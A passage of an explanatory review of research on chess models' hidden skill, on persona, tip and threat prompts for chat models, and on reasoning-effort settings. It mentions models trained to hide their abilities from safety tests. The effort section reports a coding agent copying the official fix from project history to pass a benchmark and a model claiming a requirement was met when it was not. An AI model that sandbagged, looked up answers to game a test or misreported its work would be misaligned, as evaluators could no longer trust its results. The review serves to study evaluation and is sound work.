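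### Retraining only the last layer

If Maia-2's internal state at a low rating still contains the relevant facts, a simple readout should be able to turn them into good moves. Jiao and colleagues tested this by retraining only the model's output layer, which converts the final internal state into a score for each move and holds 8.2 percent of the parameters. They trained a separate output layer to give the best move at every rating for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

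In a second experiment, the researchers left all the weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with the relevant concept, then amplified those features. The table shows the percentage of positions in which the model chose the best move, using only positions it had not trained on.

| Requested rating | Original model | Amplified features | New output layer |
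|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The new output layers nearly erased the difference between low and high ratings. The researchers trained another set using only states from the top rating, in case the first set had memorised how to treat low-rating states. Those layers still chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest rating band. Amplifying random features raised accuracy there only from 14.4 to 16.3 percent.

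On positions involving a concept they were not trained for, the new output layers were on average worse than the original in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that they had not just created a stronger player. But it also suggests that training on a single concept gave each layer a hint about the best move. For example, if the concept was an underdefended enemy piece on e5, the researchers kept only positions in which the best move dealt with that piece, so a layer could do well by learning to favour captures on e5. The 82.8 percent probably overstates how well the low-rating state could guide play without that hint. A single output layer trained on all the positions together would be a stricter test.

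A chess network can also become more accurate on selected positions while getting worse at whole games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, training a network on a fixed set of outside positions raised its accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 60 to 68 percent but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points, because it had become worse at handling the positions that arose from its own moves. Jiao and colleagues graded single moves, so their new layers might have the same problem.

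### Why this cannot locate the ceiling

The study uses only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its top rating. Accuracy at that rating is therefore 100 percent by construction, and the new output layers learned to reproduce moves that the model would already choose at that rating. The experiment shows that a model can have much more ability than it displays at a low rating. It can't show whether the model has more ability than it displays at the top rating, because the researchers excluded every position that the model fails at that rating. Testing this would require checking whether a new output layer could find the best move in those excluded positions.

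The top tag may not produce Maia-2's best play. It covers everyone rated 2000 or more, so it represents a broad group of good players rather than just the strongest. Maia-2 also learned to predict the moves people play, which include strong players' blunders.

Jiao and colleagues relate their result to safety tests, since a test that uses one prompt could miss an ability that appears with another, and some models have been trained to hide what they can do. Maia-2 had no such training and played badly at low ratings because weak players play badly. The researchers don't claim that language models asked to act like novices work the same way.

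### Where in the network the rating acts

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined how the rating changes the computation itself. He used a version of Maia-3 with eight layers, each containing 16 attention heads, which are units that pass information between squares of the board. He removed one head at a time, measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, and repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The average depth of the computation behind a move is then

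average depth = Σ (layer number × effect of removing its heads) / Σ (effect of removing its heads)

For forks that attack the king and queen together, the average depth increased at each of the 18 rating steps. From 700 to 2500, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by just over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. An early head that contributed to all four kinds of fork had roughly the same effect across ratings. Two later heads became four to eight times as influential on knight forks and accounted for 30 percent of the total effect at 2500. One of these heads seems to connect valuable pieces with the squares from which a knight could attack them.

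Litman found that the average depth of blunders also increased at higher ratings, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though blunders become less probable. So the shift to later layers doesn't seem to come simply from the network becoming more confident in good moves. It probably isn't a sign that the network looks further ahead at high ratings either, because the shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

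These findings fit reasonably well with those of Jiao and colleagues, even though the two models have different designs. A high rating seems to leave the basic description of the board unchanged and give more influence to specialised later steps. By Litman's figures, almost two-thirds of the shift for knight forks happens between ratings of 700 and 1200, and only about a tenth between 2000 and 2500. Maia-3 runs all eight layers at every rating, so asking it for a stronger player redistributes a fixed amount of computation, whereas search gave Allie more computation.

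## Does telling a chat model to be an expert or to try hard make it more accurate?

A chat model has no skill rating that users can raise, so they tell it to be an expert, promise it money or urge it to do its best. In most experiments, these prompts don't reliably make factual answers more accurate. They do change how answers read, and an expert persona can make a model worse at recalling facts or following the user's other instructions.

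### What an expert persona could change

A persona prompt might work the way a skill rating does, by giving the model evidence about who is writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful authors answer 80 percent of some questions correctly and careless authors answer 40 percent. A model that only predicts text, and puts a 20 percent chance on the author being careful, will average 48 percent. If the words "you are an expert" raise that chance to 60 percent, the average rises to 64 percent.

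Post-training already gives a chat model most of this gain, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the user mentions expertise. If the model already assigns the careful author a 95 percent probability, its accuracy averages 78 percent. An expert persona can then add at most two points, while a persona that suggests a careless author could subtract 38. So it should be much easier to make a chat model worse with a persona than to make it better.

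An expert persona can also lead a model to add common features of expert writing, such as jargon and long caveats, whether or not they help answer the question.

### 162 personas and no winner

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of personas. It tested models from four open families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Of the 162 personas, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were social roles such as mother or friend. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and others told it who it was talking to. The control prompt contained only the question.

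None of the 162 personas significantly improved accuracy over the control. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered it. The personas made no significant difference to the Qwen models in the main test, while more of them lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than of the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether personas work better when they match the subject of the question, and found that matching raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

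Picking the best persona for each question separately raised accuracy significantly, but this method chooses the persona after seeing which answers are right, which can produce a gain from luck alone. A model that answered a question correctly only 5 percent of the time, at random, would still have a better than 99.9 percent chance of getting it right at least once in 162 independent attempts. Real answers vary much less than that from one persona to another, but the same effect inflates the result.

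A useful method has to choose the persona in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried choosing the persona most similar in meaning to the question. They also trained one classifier to identify a question's subject, which it did correctly 78 percent of the time, and another to predict which personas would help. Most of these methods were only slightly better than choosing at random, and for the Qwen model they were worse.

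### How an expert persona ought to behave

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a well-behaved model should do with a persona, and proposed three criteria:

- Expertise advantage: an expert in the subject of the task should do at least as well as the model without a persona.
- Robustness: irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference.
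- Fidelity: relevant details, such as level of education, should change performance in the expected order.

The first measure is the expert persona's accuracy minus the accuracy without a persona. Robustness is the same difference for the irrelevant persona with the lowest accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the observed ranking of personas matches the expected one, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect match).

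Nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, were then tested on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert personas made performance significantly worse on 0 to 22 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from giving Llama-3.1-70B an expert persona chosen to fit each question, such as "an expert in ancient history", which significantly improved performance on 37 percent of the tasks and harmed none. With even narrower experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of the tasks and better on 11 percent. Personas tended to help or do no harm in history, but to harm performance in physics and engineering.

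Irrelevant details, such as telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green, lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Some of that drop comes from picking the worst case, because the worst of twelve names will usually look bad even if names have only random effects. However, irrelevant personas also lowered performance significantly on average. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then told the models that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect their answers, which made the largest models more robust but didn't help the smaller ones.

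The results on education fit the expectation that personas can lower performance more easily than they raise it. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, performance rose with the persona's education level, starting from "uneducated", as expected in 51 to 88 percent of the tasks. Across all models, each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, but the highest level, the graduate persona, didn't fit the pattern.

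### Better manners and worse recall

Some of the disagreement about personas may come from mixing different kinds of task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested personas on MMLU, on attempts to get harmful answers, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests for which another model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The paper's remedy, PRISM, applies what a model has learned from personas only where it seems to help. Each cell below gives the results without a persona, with a matching expert persona, and with PRISM.

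| Model | MT-Bench score | MMLU accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 / 7.53 / 7.76 | 71.7 / 69.0 / 71.7 | 60.3 / 67.3 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 / 7.16 / 8.99 | 59.8 / 58.4 / 59.8 | 85.5 / 87.4 / 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 / 7.46 / 7.76 | 68.4 / 46.3 / 68.4 | 52.9 / 62.0 / 52.9 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 / 6.73 / 6.70 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
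| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 / 6.73 / 6.81 | 52.6 / 34.4 / 52.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The personas lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models and raised refusals in the three that refused any requests without one. The other two, both R1 models, learned to reason from another model's output, in training that contained no safety examples. Results on MT-Bench were mixed. With a persona, Qwen's score on science and engineering requests rose from 7.95 to 8.55, but its coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75. In one example, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 to a question about dice, but with a mathematics persona it gave a muddled count of nine outcomes.

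Hu and colleagues attribute this to models learning different skills at different stages of training. A model learns facts in its initial training on text, and tone, format and refusal in later training to follow instructions. A persona strengthens instruction-following and, they argue, interferes with recalling facts. Longer personas reduced accuracy more, which fits this explanation. In one comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with the shortest persona and to 66.3 percent with the longest.

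But this explanation doesn't account for all the results in the table. Mistral got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play, where personas are supposed to help. Llama's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Worse recall alone would not usually push accuracy below chance, so Llama may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form. The harm also had little to do with the persona's expertise. Llama's MMLU accuracy averaged 49.1 percent across all twelve personas, most of them unrelated to the question, which is close to its result with the matching expert.

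PRISM works in five steps:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of twelve personas.
2. It answers every question both with the persona and without it.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. A small component, the gate, learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer will win.
5. An adapter, which is a small addition to the model's weights, learns to write the winning answers without the persona prompt.

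The gate switches the adapter on for a question if it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that the persona style will help. In the Qwen model, it did so for about 6 percent of MMLU questions and 73 to 78 percent of the safety prompts. PRISM therefore protects accuracy mainly by not using the persona for factual questions. Its task is easier than that of the methods Zheng and colleagues tried, because it only has to recognise a kind of task, not predict which exam question a particular persona will get right. PRISM also changes the model's weights, so a user can't get the same benefit by writing a better prompt.

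### Depth, clarity and missed instructions

A similar trade-off appears in open-ended answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions and had a different model score the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt produced them. A simple expert prompt left accuracy at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. More detailed roles, selected to fit each question, raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and slightly reduced accuracy.

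The selected roles scored slightly higher on average than no role when the user wanted advice, for example about chest pain (4.40 compared with 4.38). They scored lower than no role when the user wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates reduce inflation (4.32 compared with 4.44).

GPT-4o mini is an old model, but newer ones behave similarly. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, and wrote a second version of each without it. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. A program checked the constraints, and a language model scored the rest. The table shows how scores for four of their eight models changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale.

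| Model | Depth of expertise | Correctness | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

All eight models followed the constraints 17 to 30 points less often when given a role. Longer answers don't explain the drop, which was almost the same after adjusting for length. The gains in depth also remained after that adjustment, and other judges found them too. The correctness results are much less reliable because the effect changed sign when a different model judged the answers. These results leave open whether a persona makes recent models more or less accurate, but they show that a persona such as "you are a cardiologist" can make a model less likely to follow an instruction such as writing exactly eight sentences.

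### Tips and threats

In late 2023, a social media post suggested that models give better answers to people who promise a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested this on eleven tasks, including judging grammar, detecting sarcasm and solving word problems. They ended the prompt by promising to tip a certain amount "for a perfect response", or by saying there would be no tip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

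| Ending | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| 1 dollar | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| 10 dollars | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| 100 dollars | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| 1,000 dollars | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Offering a tip made the smallest model much more accurate, but rephrasing the question as a command also raised its accuracy, to 49.4 percent, so the money may not have caused the improvement. The two larger Llama models gave worse answers as the tip grew, and ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed.

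*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested incentives and threats on harder questions. Its prompts offered five models a thousand dollars or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch them, report them to HR or kick a puppy. Each model answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times under each prompt. On the science questions, five of 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. On the engineering questions, ten were significant.

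The largest improvement came from a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment. This raised the engineering score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by almost ten points, but no other model improved as much. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they often discussed the email instead of answering the question.

Perhaps models don't respond to tips because they have no use for money, but offering them outcomes they appeared to want didn't measurably improve their work either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven recent models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as contest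 entries, and said that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake.

Threats may make a model's code somewhat worse. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with prompts based on tactics people use on colleagues, including flattery, appeals to friendship and pressure. The pressure prompt demanded work "to the highest possible standard" and warned of "very negative consequences" otherwise. With this prompt, the models tended to write less correct and less secure code. Because the prompt combined a threat with a demand for excellence, the result doesn't show which was responsible.

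### How an average of zero can hide large swings

A prompt can change many individual answers without changing average accuracy. When Salinas and Morstatter added a single space to the end of the prompt, ChatGPT changed more than 500 of its 11,000 answers, but its accuracy only fell from 78.6 to 78.4 percent. The improvements and new mistakes nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of about 22 correct answers. Meincke and colleagues found that accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35.

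It is tempting to keep the improvements and avoid the declines. Let dᵢ be the change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly when the user adds some phrase. Someone who always knew when to add it would gain

gain = average of max(dᵢ, 0)

Suppose that among 100 questions, the phrase raises the chance by 30 points on ten, lowers it by 30 points on another ten and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is zero, and a perfect chooser would gain 3 points. But someone who guesses the direction correctly with probability p, on the questions where it matters, gains only

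3 × (2p − 1) points

That is 0.6 points if the guesses are right 60 percent of the time, and zero if they are no better than chance. Someone who can recognise the right answer could try both prompts and keep whichever answer is right, but they would have little need for the phrase.

Some of the swings may also be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time and answers it 25 times under each of two prompts, the two scores will typically differ by about 14 points even if the wording has no effect. Among 198 such questions, about three would differ by 36 points or more. If someone used those results to choose the best phrase for each question, much of the advantage could disappear on the next attempt.

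*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional phrases usually changed accuracy only slightly on average, while a system trained to choose an emotion for each question produced more reliable gains. The system learns from measured results, as automatic prompt optimisers do, so its success doesn't mean a user could guess the right phrase.

Voting is a simpler way to benefit from the variation. Salinas and Morstatter asked the same questions with several output formats and took the most common answer. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 78.6 to 79.9 percent and that of the largest Llama model from 65.0 to 69.3 percent. Nobody has to predict which format will work, because mistakes that differ between prompts tend to be outvoted, as weak chess players' varied blunders were. But voting can't remove a mistake that most prompts share. When Salinas and Morstatter combined the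 tipping prompts, the largest Llama model scored only 60.9 percent.

### Simply asking for better work

Telling a model to try hard, with no persona or reward, has a much clearer effect on writing. In the contest run by Zhou and Ackerman, some prompts ended by stressing that the contest was important and that the model needed to perform well. Language models judging blind preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time overall, 84.0 percent for essays and 61.8 percent for translations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped less. The judges preferred that work 61.2 percent of the time overall and 54.4 percent for translations.

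These results show preferences rather than accuracy, and the exhortation changed the texts in ways that can sway a judge. Incident reports grew by 66 words on average, and essays used rarer words. But there were also signs of real improvement when another model checked specific features without seeing the prompts. It found deeper arguments in the essays, more concrete action items in the incident reports and more fluent translations. The baseline prompt already presented the task as a contest, so the chance to win was evidently not enough to make the models do their best.

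Encouragement has helped much less on questions with right or wrong answers. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that encouraging phrases written by people raised accuracy by about 2.2 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for phrases written by a language model. The paper calls the benefit for factual accuracy uncertain. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), encouragement raised the motivation that Mistral 7B reported before a task from 81 to 88, but it did not raise the model's performance score, which went from 5.105 to 5.099.

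## Does the highest reasoning effort give the best results?

A higher effort setting gives a model more computation, which an encouraging phrase does not, and it raises accuracy much more reliably. Models usually solve more tasks in total at high effort than at low effort. But the highest setting is often only slightly better than the one below it, and some models do worse with more reasoning.

### What an effort setting changes

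*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes several ways developers train models to respond to an effort setting. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised the model for exceeding a token budget on each problem. The developers of Inkling gave the model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised it for every token.

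A model trained like Inkling learns, roughly, to maximise

expected score − price × tokens used

where a higher effort setting means a lower price. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and that 1,000 tokens cost 0.01. The model should then keep reasoning only while another 1,000 tokens raise its chance of being right by more than one percentage point. If a higher setting cuts the price to a tenth, it should continue for a gain of a tenth of a point. The top settings therefore pay for the least useful reasoning, so diminishing returns are to be expected. A model can also misjudge whether more reasoning will help, and Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in such training guarantees that a higher setting does at least as well on every task.

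An instruction such as "think carefully" may also make a model reason longer, but it controls reasoning less directly than the effort setting does. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises developers who see shallow reasoning to raise the effort, and to add such an instruction only if they have to keep the effort low for speed. At higher effort, Claude models may also explain their plans, summarise their changes in more detail and write more code comments, so work that looks more thorough isn't proof of better reasoning.

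The name of an effort level is a poor guide to how much reasoning the level produces. Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5, and on the open model GLM-5.2, "high" is the lowest setting that includes reasoning.

### Eight models on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues changed the effort setting of eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and agent software fixed. They used four benchmarks:

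- AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which each model attempted four times.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks an agent to fix real problems in software projects. The researchers used 44 of its tasks.

On the last two benchmarks, each model attempted each task only once per setting. The researchers also repeated SWE-Bench Pro after removing each project's history, which can contain the correct fix. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or solved tasks at the lowest setting with reasoning and at the highest setting tested. The highest setting tested was "max", except for the GPT and Claude models, where it was "xhigh" because "max" would have cost too much.

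| Model | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, as published | SWE-Bench Pro, history removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 54.5 → 79.5 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
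| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 65.9 → 70.5 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 65.9 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 65.9 → 93.2 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 59.1 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

Most of these scores rise with effort, and the mathematics results are especially clear because they average ten attempts per problem. But an intermediate setting was sometimes best. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 80.9 percent of the tasks at "high" and 73.0 percent at "max". Some agents also did surprisingly well with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3 percent that way, as many as at its highest setting and far more than at "low".

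Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money, because an agent may take more steps to make up for it. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, the agent averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at "low", and it cost over four times as much with no reasoning.

High effort is wasteful on tasks that a model can solve at any setting. On such tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on the published SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. The average number of steps nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and at each step the model had to process a growing record of its previous steps. Even if OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every setting, as OpenAI says, the increase from one setting to the next can still be large. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a multiplier than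 a budget that the model uses only when it needs to.

### Lost tasks and luck

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" reasoning effort but only 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

With one run per task, such reversals can easily be luck. Suppose higher effort raises a model's chance of solving each task from 60 to 80 percent. With a single run at each setting, the model would still, on average, solve 12 percent of the tasks only at lower effort (0.6 × 0.2) and 32 percent only at higher effort. GPT-5.6-sol's net loss of three tasks is also weak evidence of a decline, because a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58 percent of the time if the two settings were equally good.

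Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked it against published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Each task was run four times at every setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. By this stricter measure, every model still lost at least one task at each step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between "high" and "xhigh", so its total fell from 90 to 85.

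Even four runs don't eliminate luck. A model with a 30 percent chance of success per run at both settings would lose a task by this definition 18 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues found that the reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they don't claim that extra effort systematically makes models fail tasks they could otherwise solve. Whatever the reason, a user who runs the model only once at the highest setting may get a bad result.

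Some of the failures may have come from limits on cost or time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passed the tests but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, and Terminal-Bench stops agents after a set time. A high-effort run can exceed such a limit even when its reasoning is sound.

### Looking up the answer

Higher effort also changed models' strategies. On the published SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol read the correct fix in the project's history on 15.9 percent of tasks at "low" and 75.0 percent at "xhigh". In one task, the model solved the problem from its description with reasoning turned off, for $0.19. At "xhigh" it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, replaced its own file with it and confirmed that the two were identical. That run cost $1.00, and both runs passed.

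When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent, the same as at "low". Across the eight models, the average gain from the lowest to the highest setting fell from about 26 percentage points to about 8. At its highest setting, every model scored 11 to 30 points lower without the history, although with only 44 tasks the drop was statistically significant for just five models.

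A programmer may reasonably consult a project's history, but a new bug has no official fix to find there. The published test therefore exaggerated how much high effort helps a model solve new problems. The corrected test may understate the benefit, because GPT-5.6-sol tried to find answers online on 68.2 percent of the corrected tasks at "xhigh", compared with 9.1 percent at "low", and the restrictions blocked these attempts. The model might have gained more if it had put all the extra effort into solving the problem.

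Models at higher settings also checked their work more. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 checking steps at its lowest setting to 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks that it solved both times, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks that it failed both times. In those cases the extra checks didn't change the result. Checks can also test for the wrong thing. On a DNA design task, GPT-5.6-sol's high-effort run reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the official check, while the low-effort run's answer passed.

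### Opposite effects in different models

More reasoning effort can improve one model's results and worsen another's on the same tasks. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out hidden causes from pictures. Each question shows the inside of a simulated physics apparatus at the start and after each of six operations. To get any credit, the model must identify all six operations, some of which involve two controls at once.

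On 200 such questions, raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5 to 74.0 percent but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. Gemini's fall, from 31 correct answers to 16, is probably too large to be luck. The effect on Sol varied by apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 100 percent with driven pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 percent with a device that uses polarised light to show stress. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

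Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort may make a model consider more details of an image but misinterpret them, and that these mistakes then mislead the rest of its reasoning. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

More effort can also lead an agent to write more but make fewer tool calls. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7 points. On 28 tasks that test whether an agent takes initiative, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52 to 27 percent, although it could solve all the tasks when working alone at either setting. At high effort it wrote 26 percent more tokens per run, but its average number of tool calls on these tasks fell from 89 to 54.

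In other cases, more reasoning stops improving the results after a certain point. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 make 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions, such as whether to accept or reject a sample. They could calculate the best choice exactly, so they measured the model's average loss compared with that choice. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, and accepting a bad one lost 1. The average loss was 0.268 without reasoning and 0.057 with low-effort reasoning. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable improvement, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.02 at either step.

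Most of the initial gain came from avoiding one mistake. Without reasoning, Haiku often asked to continue work when no time was left, and a little reasoning was usually enough to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already had an average loss of only 0.062 without reasoning, and the researchers detected no benefit from adding it.

More reasoning effort seems to help with finding references. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 listed references for 1,000 papers, the average share that could be verified rose from 78.3 percent at low effort to 84.8 percent at high effort. Part of the increase may have come from the model choosing better-known papers, which are easier to verify, but avoiding invented references is still useful.

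### Overthinking

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues after it has stopped being useful, especially when it makes the answer worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Models may list many approaches without pursuing a promising one, or reach the right answer and then abandon it.

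A simple calculation shows when reconsidering an answer helps. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer with probability r and abandons a right one with probability w. Then

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − w) + (1 − old accuracy) × r

If r is 20 percent and w is 5 percent, one more round raises accuracy from 60 percent to 65 percent, but lowers it if it starts at 90 percent, to 87.5 percent. After many rounds, accuracy approaches r / (r + w), which is 80 percent here, whatever the starting accuracy. More reasoning can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. It can also hurt on hard questions if the model is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, which could be what happened to Gemini on CaveBench.

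A model that could detect a correct answer could stop reasoning once it reached one. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe evidence that models' internal activity often indicates whether an answer is correct, but that models don't reliably use this information to decide when to stop.

Long reasoning is not in itself evidence of overthinking. Models tend to write more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so length and error can go together even if every extra token helps. The GPT-5.5 reference study cites an experiment in which higher effort made OpenAI's o3-mini more accurate on mathematics problems overall, although within the settings tested, its longer chains of reasoning were less accurate. Testing whether additional reasoning causes errors requires varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

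*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on tasks designed to reveal harm from longer reasoning, and found several on which accuracy fell as models reasoned more. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, however, accuracy stayed high. Because the tasks were chosen to provoke overthinking, the study shows that it can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models tested are also well over a year old.

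In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, OpenAI's o3, on stories that require tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs. Accuracy fell from 83.8 percent at the lowest effort to 69.3 percent at the highest. The researchers limited models to 2,048 tokens of output wherever they could, so some models may have run out of space before they reached an answer, which could explain part of the drop. Another model's mistakes on the same test clustered in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text.

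Gong and colleagues also made the open model Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer. Its accuracy was 70.6 percent, compared with 48.1 percent when it reasoned without this limit and 55.8 percent when it didn't reason. The improvement could come from preventing overthinking or from making sure that the model gave an answer.

### When is maximum effort the right request?

If someone can check the result reliably, starting at the highest effort setting is usually unnecessary. Sun and colleagues propose "laddering": trying the lowest setting first, then the highest only if the first attempt fails an external check. On 88 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6 percent this way, compared with 83.0 percent when it always used its highest setting, and the cost fell by 17.4 percent. Laddering did at least as well as a single attempt at the highest setting for every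 model and benchmark. It cost less for all eight models on AIME and GPQA and for seven on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, but more for four on Terminal-Bench.

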